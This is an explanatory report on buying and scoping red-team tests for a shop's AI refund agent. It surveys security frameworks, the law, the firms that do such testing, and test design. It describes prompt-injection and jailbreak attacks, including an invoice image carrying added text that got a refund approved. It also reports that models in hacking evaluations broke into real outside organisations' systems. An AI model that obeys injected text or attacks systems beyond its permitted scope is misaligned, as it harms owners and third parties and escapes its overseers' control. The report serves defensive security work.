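Anyone can propose an addition to MITRE ATLAS, and MITRE now publishes a new release every month. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 companies for their help with the latest round, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques aimed at agents. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to about 101 in May 2026, by MITRE's and CyberDefenders' counts. A test plan drawn from the September release would have lacked about a third of the techniques in the May release.

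ATLAS helps testers plan an attack and describe it in terms that defenders can look up, but it does not require any test. If a stranger's e-mail makes the shop's agent reveal customers' addresses, the testers can report a prompt injection, followed by "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and then "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The shop can then ask at which step its staff would have noticed the attack. MITRE has also begun to write software that replays attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

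### Catalogues of controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. Specialist working groups draft and review the matrix. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, making it far more detailed than Google's SAIF, which has 24 controls. It extends an older matrix for cloud services, which already called for regular penetration tests by independent third parties. Companies can fill in a matching questionnaire about their own controls, but a supplier's answers have the same weakness as any self-assessment.

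NIST's staff write its documents and release drafts for public comment. The *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 suggests actions for managing the risks of generative AI, including red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. It also warns, in a passage that Promptfoo quotes, that the quality of the results depends on the red team's background and expertise. The *Cyber AI Profile*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Both profiles are voluntary.

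The European standards body ETSI gives the clearest instruction to test. Its standard EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code of practice, sets 13 principles for securing AI models and systems. National standards organisations approved it as a European Standard around the start of 2026. Under one principle, developers must test the security of a model or system before releasing it, and operators must test a system before putting it into use, with the developer's support. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them.

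The standard is voluntary too, unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding, and it does not fix how many attacks are enough.

### Testing procedures

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four parts, each with a checklist: the model, the application around it, the infrastructure, and the behaviour of the whole system in use. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now places a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* above the guide, along with criteria for judging firms that offer red teaming.

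NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarised the manual's eight phases when version 1.0 opened for public comment in July. Testers first agree on objectives and rules, then gather information about the target, for example by inferring from its refusals which family of models it uses. Before attacking, they map every point where someone could influence the system and match known threats to those points, using the OWASP lists and ATLAS. If an attack works, they check whether its effect outlasts the session and how far it could spread, and they measure the damage.

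The last two phases cover reporting and repair. The manual's measures include the attack success rate and *pass@k*, here the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Both require testers to count attempts. After the engagement, testers develop a way to detect each confirmed attack and turn the attack into a test that the owner can rerun automatically. A firm that follows the manual therefore commits to much more than one that promises to cover a list of risks.

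### What the law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has explicitly required adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model, but only from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must conduct and document the testing to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of society. The Act calls their models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

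The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to test how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. An improper refund is not a systemic risk, so a developer can fully meet this duty without testing any of the attacks that concern the shop. The developer must also document its testing for the EU's AI Office, but the Act does not entitle the shop to see the results.

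Article 15 of the Act sets a cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. These systems must withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not mention red-teaming, though a provider would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without testing it against some. The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

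A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop has customers in the EU, its most direct duty comes from the older General Data Protection Regulation. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. This requirement covers the order database and anything that can read it, including the agent.

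The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposals cover powerful models and their developers, so even if one became law, the shop would still have to arrange its own test.

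### What a promise to cover the OWASP list is worth

Because the law requires so little, what a buyer gets depends largely on the sales page and the contract. KoreLogic advertises "OWASP LLM Top 10 Coverage" on its page. Kroll calls the list a baseline and promises to also examine the risks in the client's own business. Neither company specifies on its page how many attempts its testers will make.

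One attempt per entry, ten in all, would be enough to make the promise literally true. Suppose that a system has a weakness under every entry and that each attack works on 2% of tries, independently of the others. The chance that all ten attempts fail is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

The shop would then have an 82% chance of getting a report that covers the whole list and finds nothing. Some entries are also hard to test by attack. The shop's testers cannot access the data another company used to train the model, so they may cover poisoning by asking a question. Kroll openly says it surveys clients about the parts of a system its testers cannot reach.

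The promise also leaves the edition unspecified. At the end of August 2026, KoreLogic's page still used the 2023 list's names "insecure output handling", "training data poisoning" and "model denial of service". The firm may well test against the current list, and its page offers much beyond OWASP, including tests of agents. But anyone who worked strictly from the 2023 list would have no entry for hidden context exposure or weaknesses in the document index.

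A more basic limit is that a general list cannot contain the rules of one business. The shop may require that a refund go only to the card that paid, or that a customer who asks by both e-mail and telephone be refunded only once. If the agent breaks such a rule, a tester can file the finding under excessive agency, but reading that entry would not have led the tester to check for it. Without that check, an agent that sends $150 to the wrong card may appear to be working perfectly.

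Even so, a common baseline is useful. If every firm used its own categories, a buyer could not compare two offers, or this year's report with last year's. Without a shared list, a first-time buyer might not think to ask how much computing one malicious e-mail could use up, and a tester who enjoys jailbreaks might neglect less interesting entries. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports from the consultancy's own experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, though using a list can become one too. The list's 2026 edition also has an appendix that matches its entries to nine other frameworks, so one finding can serve several audits.

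The shop can keep the baseline and make the promise more exact in the contract. The contract should name the edition, and the report should give the number of attempts for each entry and identify any entry the testers checked only by asking questions. The shop should also provide its own list of things the agent must never do, with the refund to the wrong card near the top.

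## Who carries out the tests

The shop could have its own staff attack the agent, hire a firm to do it, invite the public to try, or use software that attacks it automatically. These testers differ in what they can see of the system, who pays them, and what they may publish. The table describes typical arrangements, which have many exceptions.

| Tester | Access | Who pays | What becomes public | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
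|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Source code, logs, the people who built the system | The owner | Whatever the owner chooses | Flaws that depend on how the product works inside | Mistakes the builders and testers share; unfamiliar languages and trades |
| General security firm | Whatever the contract allows | The client | Usually nothing | Weak links between the model and other software | The newest attacks on models |
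| AI specialist | Anything from public access to unreleased models | AI developers and business clients | Rankings, and results that developers quote | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | A client's own business rules |
| Public contest or bug bounty | A public or simulated version | Sponsors, or the owner for each valid finding | Sometimes a paper, months later | Odd attacks that few people would think of | Anything the rules do not reward |
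| Government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Taxpayers | Selected research | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in leading models | Nearly everything about one shop's product |
| Automated attacker | Whatever its operator connects it to | The operator | Whatever the operator chooses | Many variations on known attacks | Failures that nobody told it to look for |

### In-house teams and what they lack

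Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA all have their own AI red teams. Microsoft's had tested 100 generative AI products by January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). An in-house team can read the code and ask the engineer who wrote it what a strange result means. It can also retest the product after a fix without negotiating a new contract. But its members report to the company whose product they are attacking, and they usually need permission to publish.

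They may also not know enough. On 27 July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance to fill a gap in the company's own testing. Microsoft believes that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist knowledge, several languages or familiarity with a region, and that no single internal team has all of these. Similarly, if the shop's staff write every test e-mail in English, they will not learn whether the agent is easier to fool in Polish.

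The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents without asking for particular results. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. If the other labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. A gift of $25,000 helps a lab but doesn't pay for much testing, and the labs can spend it on research that doesn't involve Microsoft products.

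The second part comes closer to addressing the stated gap. Microsoft is recruiting a network of outside specialists to join its red team on tests that need their knowledge of a language, a trade or a class of attack. The announcement does not specify how Microsoft will pay them or whether they may publish their findings. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who heads the red team, presented the alliance alongside several commercial security launches, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) covered them together.

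### Firms for hire

General security firms such as Kroll, NCC Group, Bishop Fox and Trail of Bits tested websites and corporate networks long before they tested AI. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm carried out more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and has over 30 consultants for this work. One client was a retailer with a system much like the shop's. Customers uploaded a picture of a receipt, an AI agent checked it against the purchase record, and the software either paid the refund or sent the case to a person. Kroll's testers added text to the picture of an invoice, and the agent approved the refund immediately, without manual review.

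The model fell for an ordinary indirect prompt injection. The mistake cost money because the payment process accepted the agent's approval as final, and a tester who knows payment systems will look for that kind of connection. In another engagement, Kroll got past the filter in front of an online pharmacy's question-answering system and made the system give wrong information about drugs. Kroll sells this testing and chose these examples, so they show what such a firm can find but give little evidence of how often it does.

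CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* offers three distinct services: a penetration test based on the OWASP list, a simulated attack designed around the client's own use of AI, and an exercise in which one team attacks while another tries to detect the attack. The exercise is of little use to a company that has nobody monitoring its logs. Calif, a smaller firm that has red-teamed AI systems since 2023, also tests the software and hardware around them. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

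None of these three firms advertises a price or a duration for an AI test. Buyers have to ask for quotes, which are hard to compare unless each one gives the number of working days, the testers' seniority and the number of attempts.

AI specialists know more about models. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, had more than 20 customers in May 2026, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Eleven recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, cited Gray Swan's evaluations. Irregular, an Israeli firm with 50 employees, works for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Much of its work is capability evaluation, including vetting models' hacking abilities with the UK government, and the shop would learn little about refunds from it. A faulty test set-up from Irregular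 also let customers' models reach the open internet in 2026, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026).

HiddenLayer first checks models and the software packages they depend on for tampering, then runs red-team exercises against them and monitors the live system for attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). A company that downloads free models from the internet needs the tampering check more than one that rents access to a large developer's model.

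Specialists also publish more than general firms do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a report on each of 78 models and explains its methods, though the company keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. The nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of models' safeguards in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The shop can use both for free when it chooses a model to rent, but neither covers the mailbox or the payment software.

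### Contests and bounties

Gray Swan's Arena grew out of a contest in September and October 2024. Gray Swan (2024) reports that 631 participants made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The prizes came to 40 cents an attempt, far less than any firm could charge, and most participants presumably won nothing.

The relaunch on 20 October 2026 came with Gray Swan's largest contest so far, on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared every week until 2 November. Participants attack agents in simulated environments, so a successful injection harms nobody. Before a contest, Gray Swan and outside testers attack the simulation to see whether an agent could escape.

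Models in Gray Swan's public Arena have their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, where it sometimes uses models without safeguards and admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. These contests can expose weaknesses that the public ones cannot, but participants are not allowed to disclose what they find.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of able attackers has shrunk since the targets became agents. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, but he said that number had held steady only because Gray Swan worked to keep members interested. The relaunched site offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid engagements. He thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent without years of experience.

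Gray Swan sells access to that pool, so it has a commercial interest in making it look good. The remark goes against that interest, and it is bad news for buyers. If even the best-known contest has to work to keep its attackers, buyers have reason to ask a small firm that advertises a large team of experts in attacking agents who those experts are.

Participants will also do what the rules reward. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successful attacks overall. A contestant who has found one good trick can move up that kind of ranking by repeating it. The same contest had a better rule for a separate prize, awarded for getting models to refuse harmless requests, where each entry had to differ meaningfully from the contestant's others. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training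 on a larger number of injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set may be the same attack repeated.

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. In November 2024, Microsoft doubled its payments for flaws in AI products and gave researchers direct contact with its engineers and AI red team (techyes, 2024). Researchers with the best submissions also earned a place at a hacking event at the company's headquarters.

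A bounty costs the owner little when nobody finds a flaw, because the researchers risk working for nothing. That risk may also put them off trying, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the system is secure. The owner can't tell whether fifty skilled people tried the refund tool and failed or whether nobody tried. A paid engagement at least produces a record of what the testers attempted. A bounty works best after such an engagement, when the easy flaws have been fixed and each payment is likely to be for a new one.

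### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the public testing of leading models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) announced agreements with both. Microsoft and CAISI are to develop shared methods, datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems, partly so that others can repeat the tests.

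The institutes are not funded by fees from the companies they test, which removes one reason to go easy on them. But they depend on those companies for early access, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from AISI in 2026, the first time it had excluded the institute from testing one of its models before release.

The shop should not expect either institute to test its agent. It benefits indirectly, through safer models and published methods.

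### Automated attackers

A system that changes every week needs to be attacked every week, and human testers are too slow for that. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI says it built an automated attacker because existing methods did not scale and its latest models already scored near the top of the commonly used tests. The company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other, so the attacker has to keep finding new approaches as its opponent learns.

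OpenAI uses GPT-Red in its own release process, but similar tools are available to other companies. Gray Swan's Shade attacks a client's system automatically and can run each time a programmer changes the software. Promptfoo offers a free, open-source tool. Security firms also use such tools. Kroll has its own models that write attacks on other models, and in October 2026 TrustedSec announced plans to use OpenAI's security models in client work, with its consultants checking every finding.

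An automated attacker still needs someone to define what counts as a failure. It can send the shop's agent 10,000 e-mails overnight and still miss every refund to the wrong card if nobody has specified that such refunds are failures. If the attacking program and the shop's agent run on the same developer's models, they may also overlook the same problems, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

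### Who owns the testers

Many AI security firms that were independent in 2024 now belong to larger companies. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists the main purchases and their prices, some of which are estimates. The table combines that list with later announcements.

| Firm | Position by late 2026 | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Bought by Cisco | About $500 million |
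| Protect AI | Bought by Palo Alto Networks | $650 million |
| Lakera | Bought by Check Point | About $300 million |
| Prompt Security | Bought by SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | Bought by F5 | $180 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI has announced its purchase | |
| Gray Swan | Independent; investors include the venture arm of Snowflake, a data company | $40 million raised in May 2026 |
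| HiddenLayer | Independent; investors include Microsoft's venture fund | $100 million raised in September 2026 |
| Irregular | Independent; Sequoia Capital led its first announced round | $80 million raised in 2025 |
| NCC Group | Listed on the London stock market | |

Some of the prices are uncertain. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, reports only that the Protect AI deal was worth more than $500 million. Ownership can also change quickly. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that Irregular was still negotiating a new investment. NCC Group's *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review* (2026) announced in June that the company would remain listed, after it had considered its options for months.

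Most of the buyers sell security software, and they bought these firms mainly to add AI protection to their products. Forrester says the purpose of the Lakera deal is to embed guardrails for language models and agents. The red team then works for a company that sells fixes for the problems it finds. This is more likely to distort the team's advice than its findings, since prompt injections are easy enough to find without inventing any. For example, the team might recommend a filter that its owner sells instead of a lower refund limit in the payment software, which would cost nothing.

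A testing company that stays independent can still have a financial interest in the results. Gray Swan sells Cygnal, a product that blocks attacks, and trains it on attacks that Arena participants invent. Training on recent attacks by skilled people improves the product, but selling it also means that Gray Swan can profit when a client does badly on its tests.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different concern. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said that more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies use Promptfoo's tools. Some of those companies must be using them to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. Promptfoo has promised to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting other developers' models. Outsiders can check the public code to see whether it treats all models alike, but not how much effort OpenAI puts into new attacks on its own models compared with attacks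 on others'.

### Who decides what the public learns

The company under test usually pays the tester, sets the terms and decides what to publish. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while people question the field's science and independence.

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a working attack too early helps criminals. But it does harm if the company can extend it indefinitely, so setting a fixed number of days matters more than agreeing to the principle of a delay.

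Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff are to work inside the company as "embedded assessors" and examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the voluntary programme, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

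Testers with close ties to AI companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection in which contestants broke all 13 models. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, nine for Gray Swan and five for the two government institutes. Publishing was probably easier because no company was the only one to do badly. A company that receives a bad private report on its own models has much less reason to publish it.

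Companies that insist on their own terms have a serious reply, which is that outsiders without access find less. Some invented numbers for the shop show why. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of malicious e-mails, and that the model ignores 95% of those that get through. A tester who can only send e-mails sees the two defences combined, with a success rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005,$$

or one in 2,000. After 200 e-mails, this tester has about a 10% chance of having seen even one success, and would probably report that the agent resists attack. A tester with permission to switch off the filter would see about ten successes in 200 tries. The shop would then know that the filter does nearly all the work, and that anyone who finds a way past it will succeed once in every twenty attempts.

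Access to the system makes a test better and requires the owner's consent. This is a reason to cooperate with the owner, but not to let the owner control the conclusions. A contract can grant full access and still fix the fee in advance, give the owner 60 days for repairs, and let the tester then publish a summary without the details of the attacks.

Independence is a smaller problem for the shop than for an AI developer. The shop bears the losses from its own mistakes, so it has good reason to want to hear about problems, and it doesn't have to publish the results. A conflict of interest is more likely to arise inside the company. If the manager who built the agent also chooses the tester and edits the report, the owner may hear only the good results. The same risk arises if a contractor who built the agent also arranges the test. The shop would also need a more independent test if it wanted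 to show the result to someone else, such as an insurer.

### Questions for a prospective tester

A buyer can settle most of this before signing.

- Who will do the work, and what agents with tools have those people attacked before? A company's fame is no guide to the two consultants it sends.
- How many working days and how many attempts does the price include, and how much of the attacking will a program do?
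- What access do the testers want? A firm that asks for none may be planning to run a standard set of prompts.
- Who owns the firm, who has invested in it, and does it sell anything that its report might recommend?
- Does it work for the developer of the model, or for whoever built the system? Calif offers product reviews on the grounds that it has no relationship with the vendor to protect, which a buyer should confirm for each vendor, given its list of customers.
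- Who receives the full report, and can anyone in the buyer's company change it first?
- Will the testers count a repeated trick as one finding or as many?
- Does the price include a second test after the repairs?

### Testers for the shop's agent

The shop's own staff should test first, because they know the refund rules and can check in a day or two whether the payment software enforces them. They don't need to fool the model to do this, and the shop shouldn't pay a consultant to find a missing $200 limit.

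For the main tests, the shop should hire a general security firm that has already tested agents connected to payments or customer records. The worst outcomes for the shop are stolen money and leaked addresses, both of which pass through ordinary software, and Kroll's refund case shows that such firms can trace an attack from the picture of a receipt to the payment. The firm should have full access, including the agent's instructions, its logs and the ability to turn the filter on and off. It should not be the company that sells the shop's filter. Someone other than the agent's builder should receive the report.

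Between engagements, the shop can run an open-source automated attack tool whenever it changes the instructions or the developer updates the model. The staff should add their own forbidden outcomes to the tool, along with every attack the firm found.

An AI specialist would be the better first choice if the shop had trained its own model or if the agent could do much more than refund $200. As it is, the shop gets most of the benefit of the specialists' work by reading their public rankings before it rents a model. The shop can delay a bug bounty until it has repaired what the firm found and has someone to read the reports. It would also have to give participants test accounts so that they don't experiment on real customers' orders.

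## Setting the scope and keeping the test contained

The shop has hired a security firm to attack its support agent. Before testing starts, they agree in writing on what the testers may attack, how, and for how long. This document, the *scope*, gives the testers permission to do things that could otherwise be crimes. It also limits what their report can cover, because they won't find flaws in anything they had no permission or time to examine.

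### Attacker, target and conditions

A scope starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what access and resources they would have, and what they would want. The obvious attacker for the shop is a stranger with an e-mail account who wants money. A customer with a genuine order is more dangerous, since the agent will find a matching purchase when it checks. A dishonest employee could edit the help documents that the agent consults. If the testers imitate only the stranger, the test won't show what the employee could do. Resources matter too, because someone with a free afternoon may write thirty e-mails, while an organised group can run a program that sends thousands.

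The shop next chooses which components to include. Without the payment software, the testers can show that the agent requested an improper refund but not whether any money would have moved. Without the staff approval screen, they can't tell whether an employee would have noticed. The shop can give permission to test only what it controls, and its model and payment service belong to other companies. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that they asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no response, and left those models out. The shop should ask its suppliers well before the firm's paid days begin, because a component may have to be left out if its supplier doesn't reply.

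Testers who know only what a customer can see will spend much of their time working out how the system is built. Their results give some indication of what an outsider could achieve in the same period. Testers who can read the agent's instructions, logs and source code find more per day, but their results don't show how hard the same discoveries would be for an outsider. The shop can get some of both benefits if the testers start as outsiders and get full access after a day or two. The outsider phase has to come first because testers can't forget what they have read.

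The shop must also decide whether to test its live system or a copy. On the live system, a successful attack pays out real money or exposes a real address, so the testers have to hold back just when an attack starts to work. They can finish the attack on a copy with made-up customers, but they will miss mistakes that exist only in the live system, such as a refund limit that a programmer set in the copy and forgot to set in the live version. Someone on the staff should compare the two sets of settings. They can also safely check the live payment software by requesting a $201 refund to the company's own card.

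Time and the number of attempts come next. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A short test mostly rules out finding rare failures. Suppose an attack works on a share *p* of tries, independently each time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the testers need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

tries. That is 149 tries if the attack works 2% of the time, and about 1,500 if it works 0.2% of the time. If the shop wants the first level of assurance for four forbidden outcomes in three languages, it needs 12 × 149 = 1,788 attempts. A program can send that many overnight. Skilled people do better than the formula suggests because they adapt an attack that nearly worked, which raises *p*, so the calculation is mainly a guide to the automated part of the budget.

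### What the written instructions do to the results

The testers, whether people or programs, also need instructions. Buyers have a reason not to leave the wording to the firm, because instructions can vary in many ways. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the target, the permitted and forbidden actions, the division of roles, the method of judging, the format for reports, the limits on time and queries, whether testers work simultaneously, and what they gain by succeeding.

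Tests vary widely along each dimension. In one exercise, people had to make the AI behave badly and could decide everything else themselves, while some automated methods use prompts of more than five hundred words. Two tests of the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore involve almost entirely different tasks for the testers.

To measure how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, Britain's AISI and the Korean university KAIST had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest level named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison. One attacking model then wrote 100 attacks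 from each set, and an automatic procedure refined them against five target models, giving 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%; intermediate 16.1%; narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
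| Definition of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The averages for each level of detail hide opposite trends. For harms to autonomy and for physical harms, success fell steadily as the instructions became narrower. The narrowest instructions worked best only for psychological harm, where they succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the intermediate ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow instruction focuses the search, which helps unless the target is heavily guarded or the focus is too tight. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and naming a specific danger cut this to about 5%.

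They also compared the effect of the instructions with the effect of the model under attack. Switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. Both effects are moderate, and all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack worked. Still, a change in the assignment can shift the result nearly as much as a change of model, which should worry a buyer who wants to know which model is safer.

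Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage depends largely on how the test is designed. Finding few failures in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the system. They think a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it, and they want testers to publish those instructions or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

The percentages don't transfer to the shop, because programs wrote all the attacks and the harms were things like dangerous advice, not security flaws such as an improper refund. The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the one on detail, because they rest on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. A single model judged every answer. The general patterns still held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target. Feffer and colleagues think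 definitions may trigger safety refusals, but a human tester won't refuse the job after reading a definition of an improper refund.

The conclusion about coverage is more reliable than the numbers, since testers of any kind mostly look where they are asked to look. To protect itself, the shop could split the budget. Testers would spend part of their time working from one broad sentence, such as "cause a loss to the shop or its customers", and the rest pursuing specific forbidden outcomes, with examples of frauds the shop has already suffered. Whoever judges the results has the most need for an exact definition of a failure. Rewriting the instructions takes almost no effort, so it is also worth trying when a test finds suspiciously few problems.

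### Stopping rules and urgent findings

A test can run until the budget is gone. Ending it at the first success is cheaper, but the shop may then fix one way in without knowing that five others remain. A better rule for a paid engagement is to record the success, set that route aside and try others.

Emergencies need a different rule, with conditions that a person or a program can recognise immediately. For the shop, these might be a real customer's name in the test data, a message leaving the test network, or any movement of real money. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to be reachable whenever an attack program is running, including at night.

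The scope should also specify which findings can't wait for the final report. If the testers discover on the second day that any customer can read any other customer's orders, the live agent may have the same flaw, and a report three weeks later is too late. The scope should give the name and telephone number of a contact for urgent findings, and a deadline in hours for reporting them. Some findings will concern a supplier, such as the model's developer, so the two sides should agree in advance who will notify it.

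These precautions are worth taking even for a shop. In the summer of 2026, some of the most experienced testers in the field lost control of their own tests, partly because scope rules were missing and reporting was slow.

### Tests that reached the real internet

These tests measured how well the model could hack, so the model was the attacker. Testers often switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to see the model's full ability. In a common format called *capture the flag*, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The exercise usually runs in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from other systems.

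Irregular had mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during its tests. The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached quickly had not noticed the access.

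The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it had used to search for runs with internet access had overlooked one set of transcripts. The incident dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by its model Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

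This had several causes. Each prompt included the false statement that the model had no internet access, an error Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the runs began, and nobody was watching the runs live. In one scenario, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website, so a model that failed to reach the simulated target could find the real site, which it had not been instructed to avoid.

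Anthropic normally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to catch something this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This seems fair, given that the review began only after another company's disclosure.

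Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms the open connection and the clash of names. The firm had checked the name when it designed the scenario but missed a little-known domain. It now wants to repeat the check before every run, since people constantly register new domains. The paper says the firm runs thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Monitoring software was little help because everything a model does in a hacking exercise looks like an attack.

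Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also says that no particular model's behaviour was notable, because the real website was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why they went ahead.

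### An open door and a broken lock

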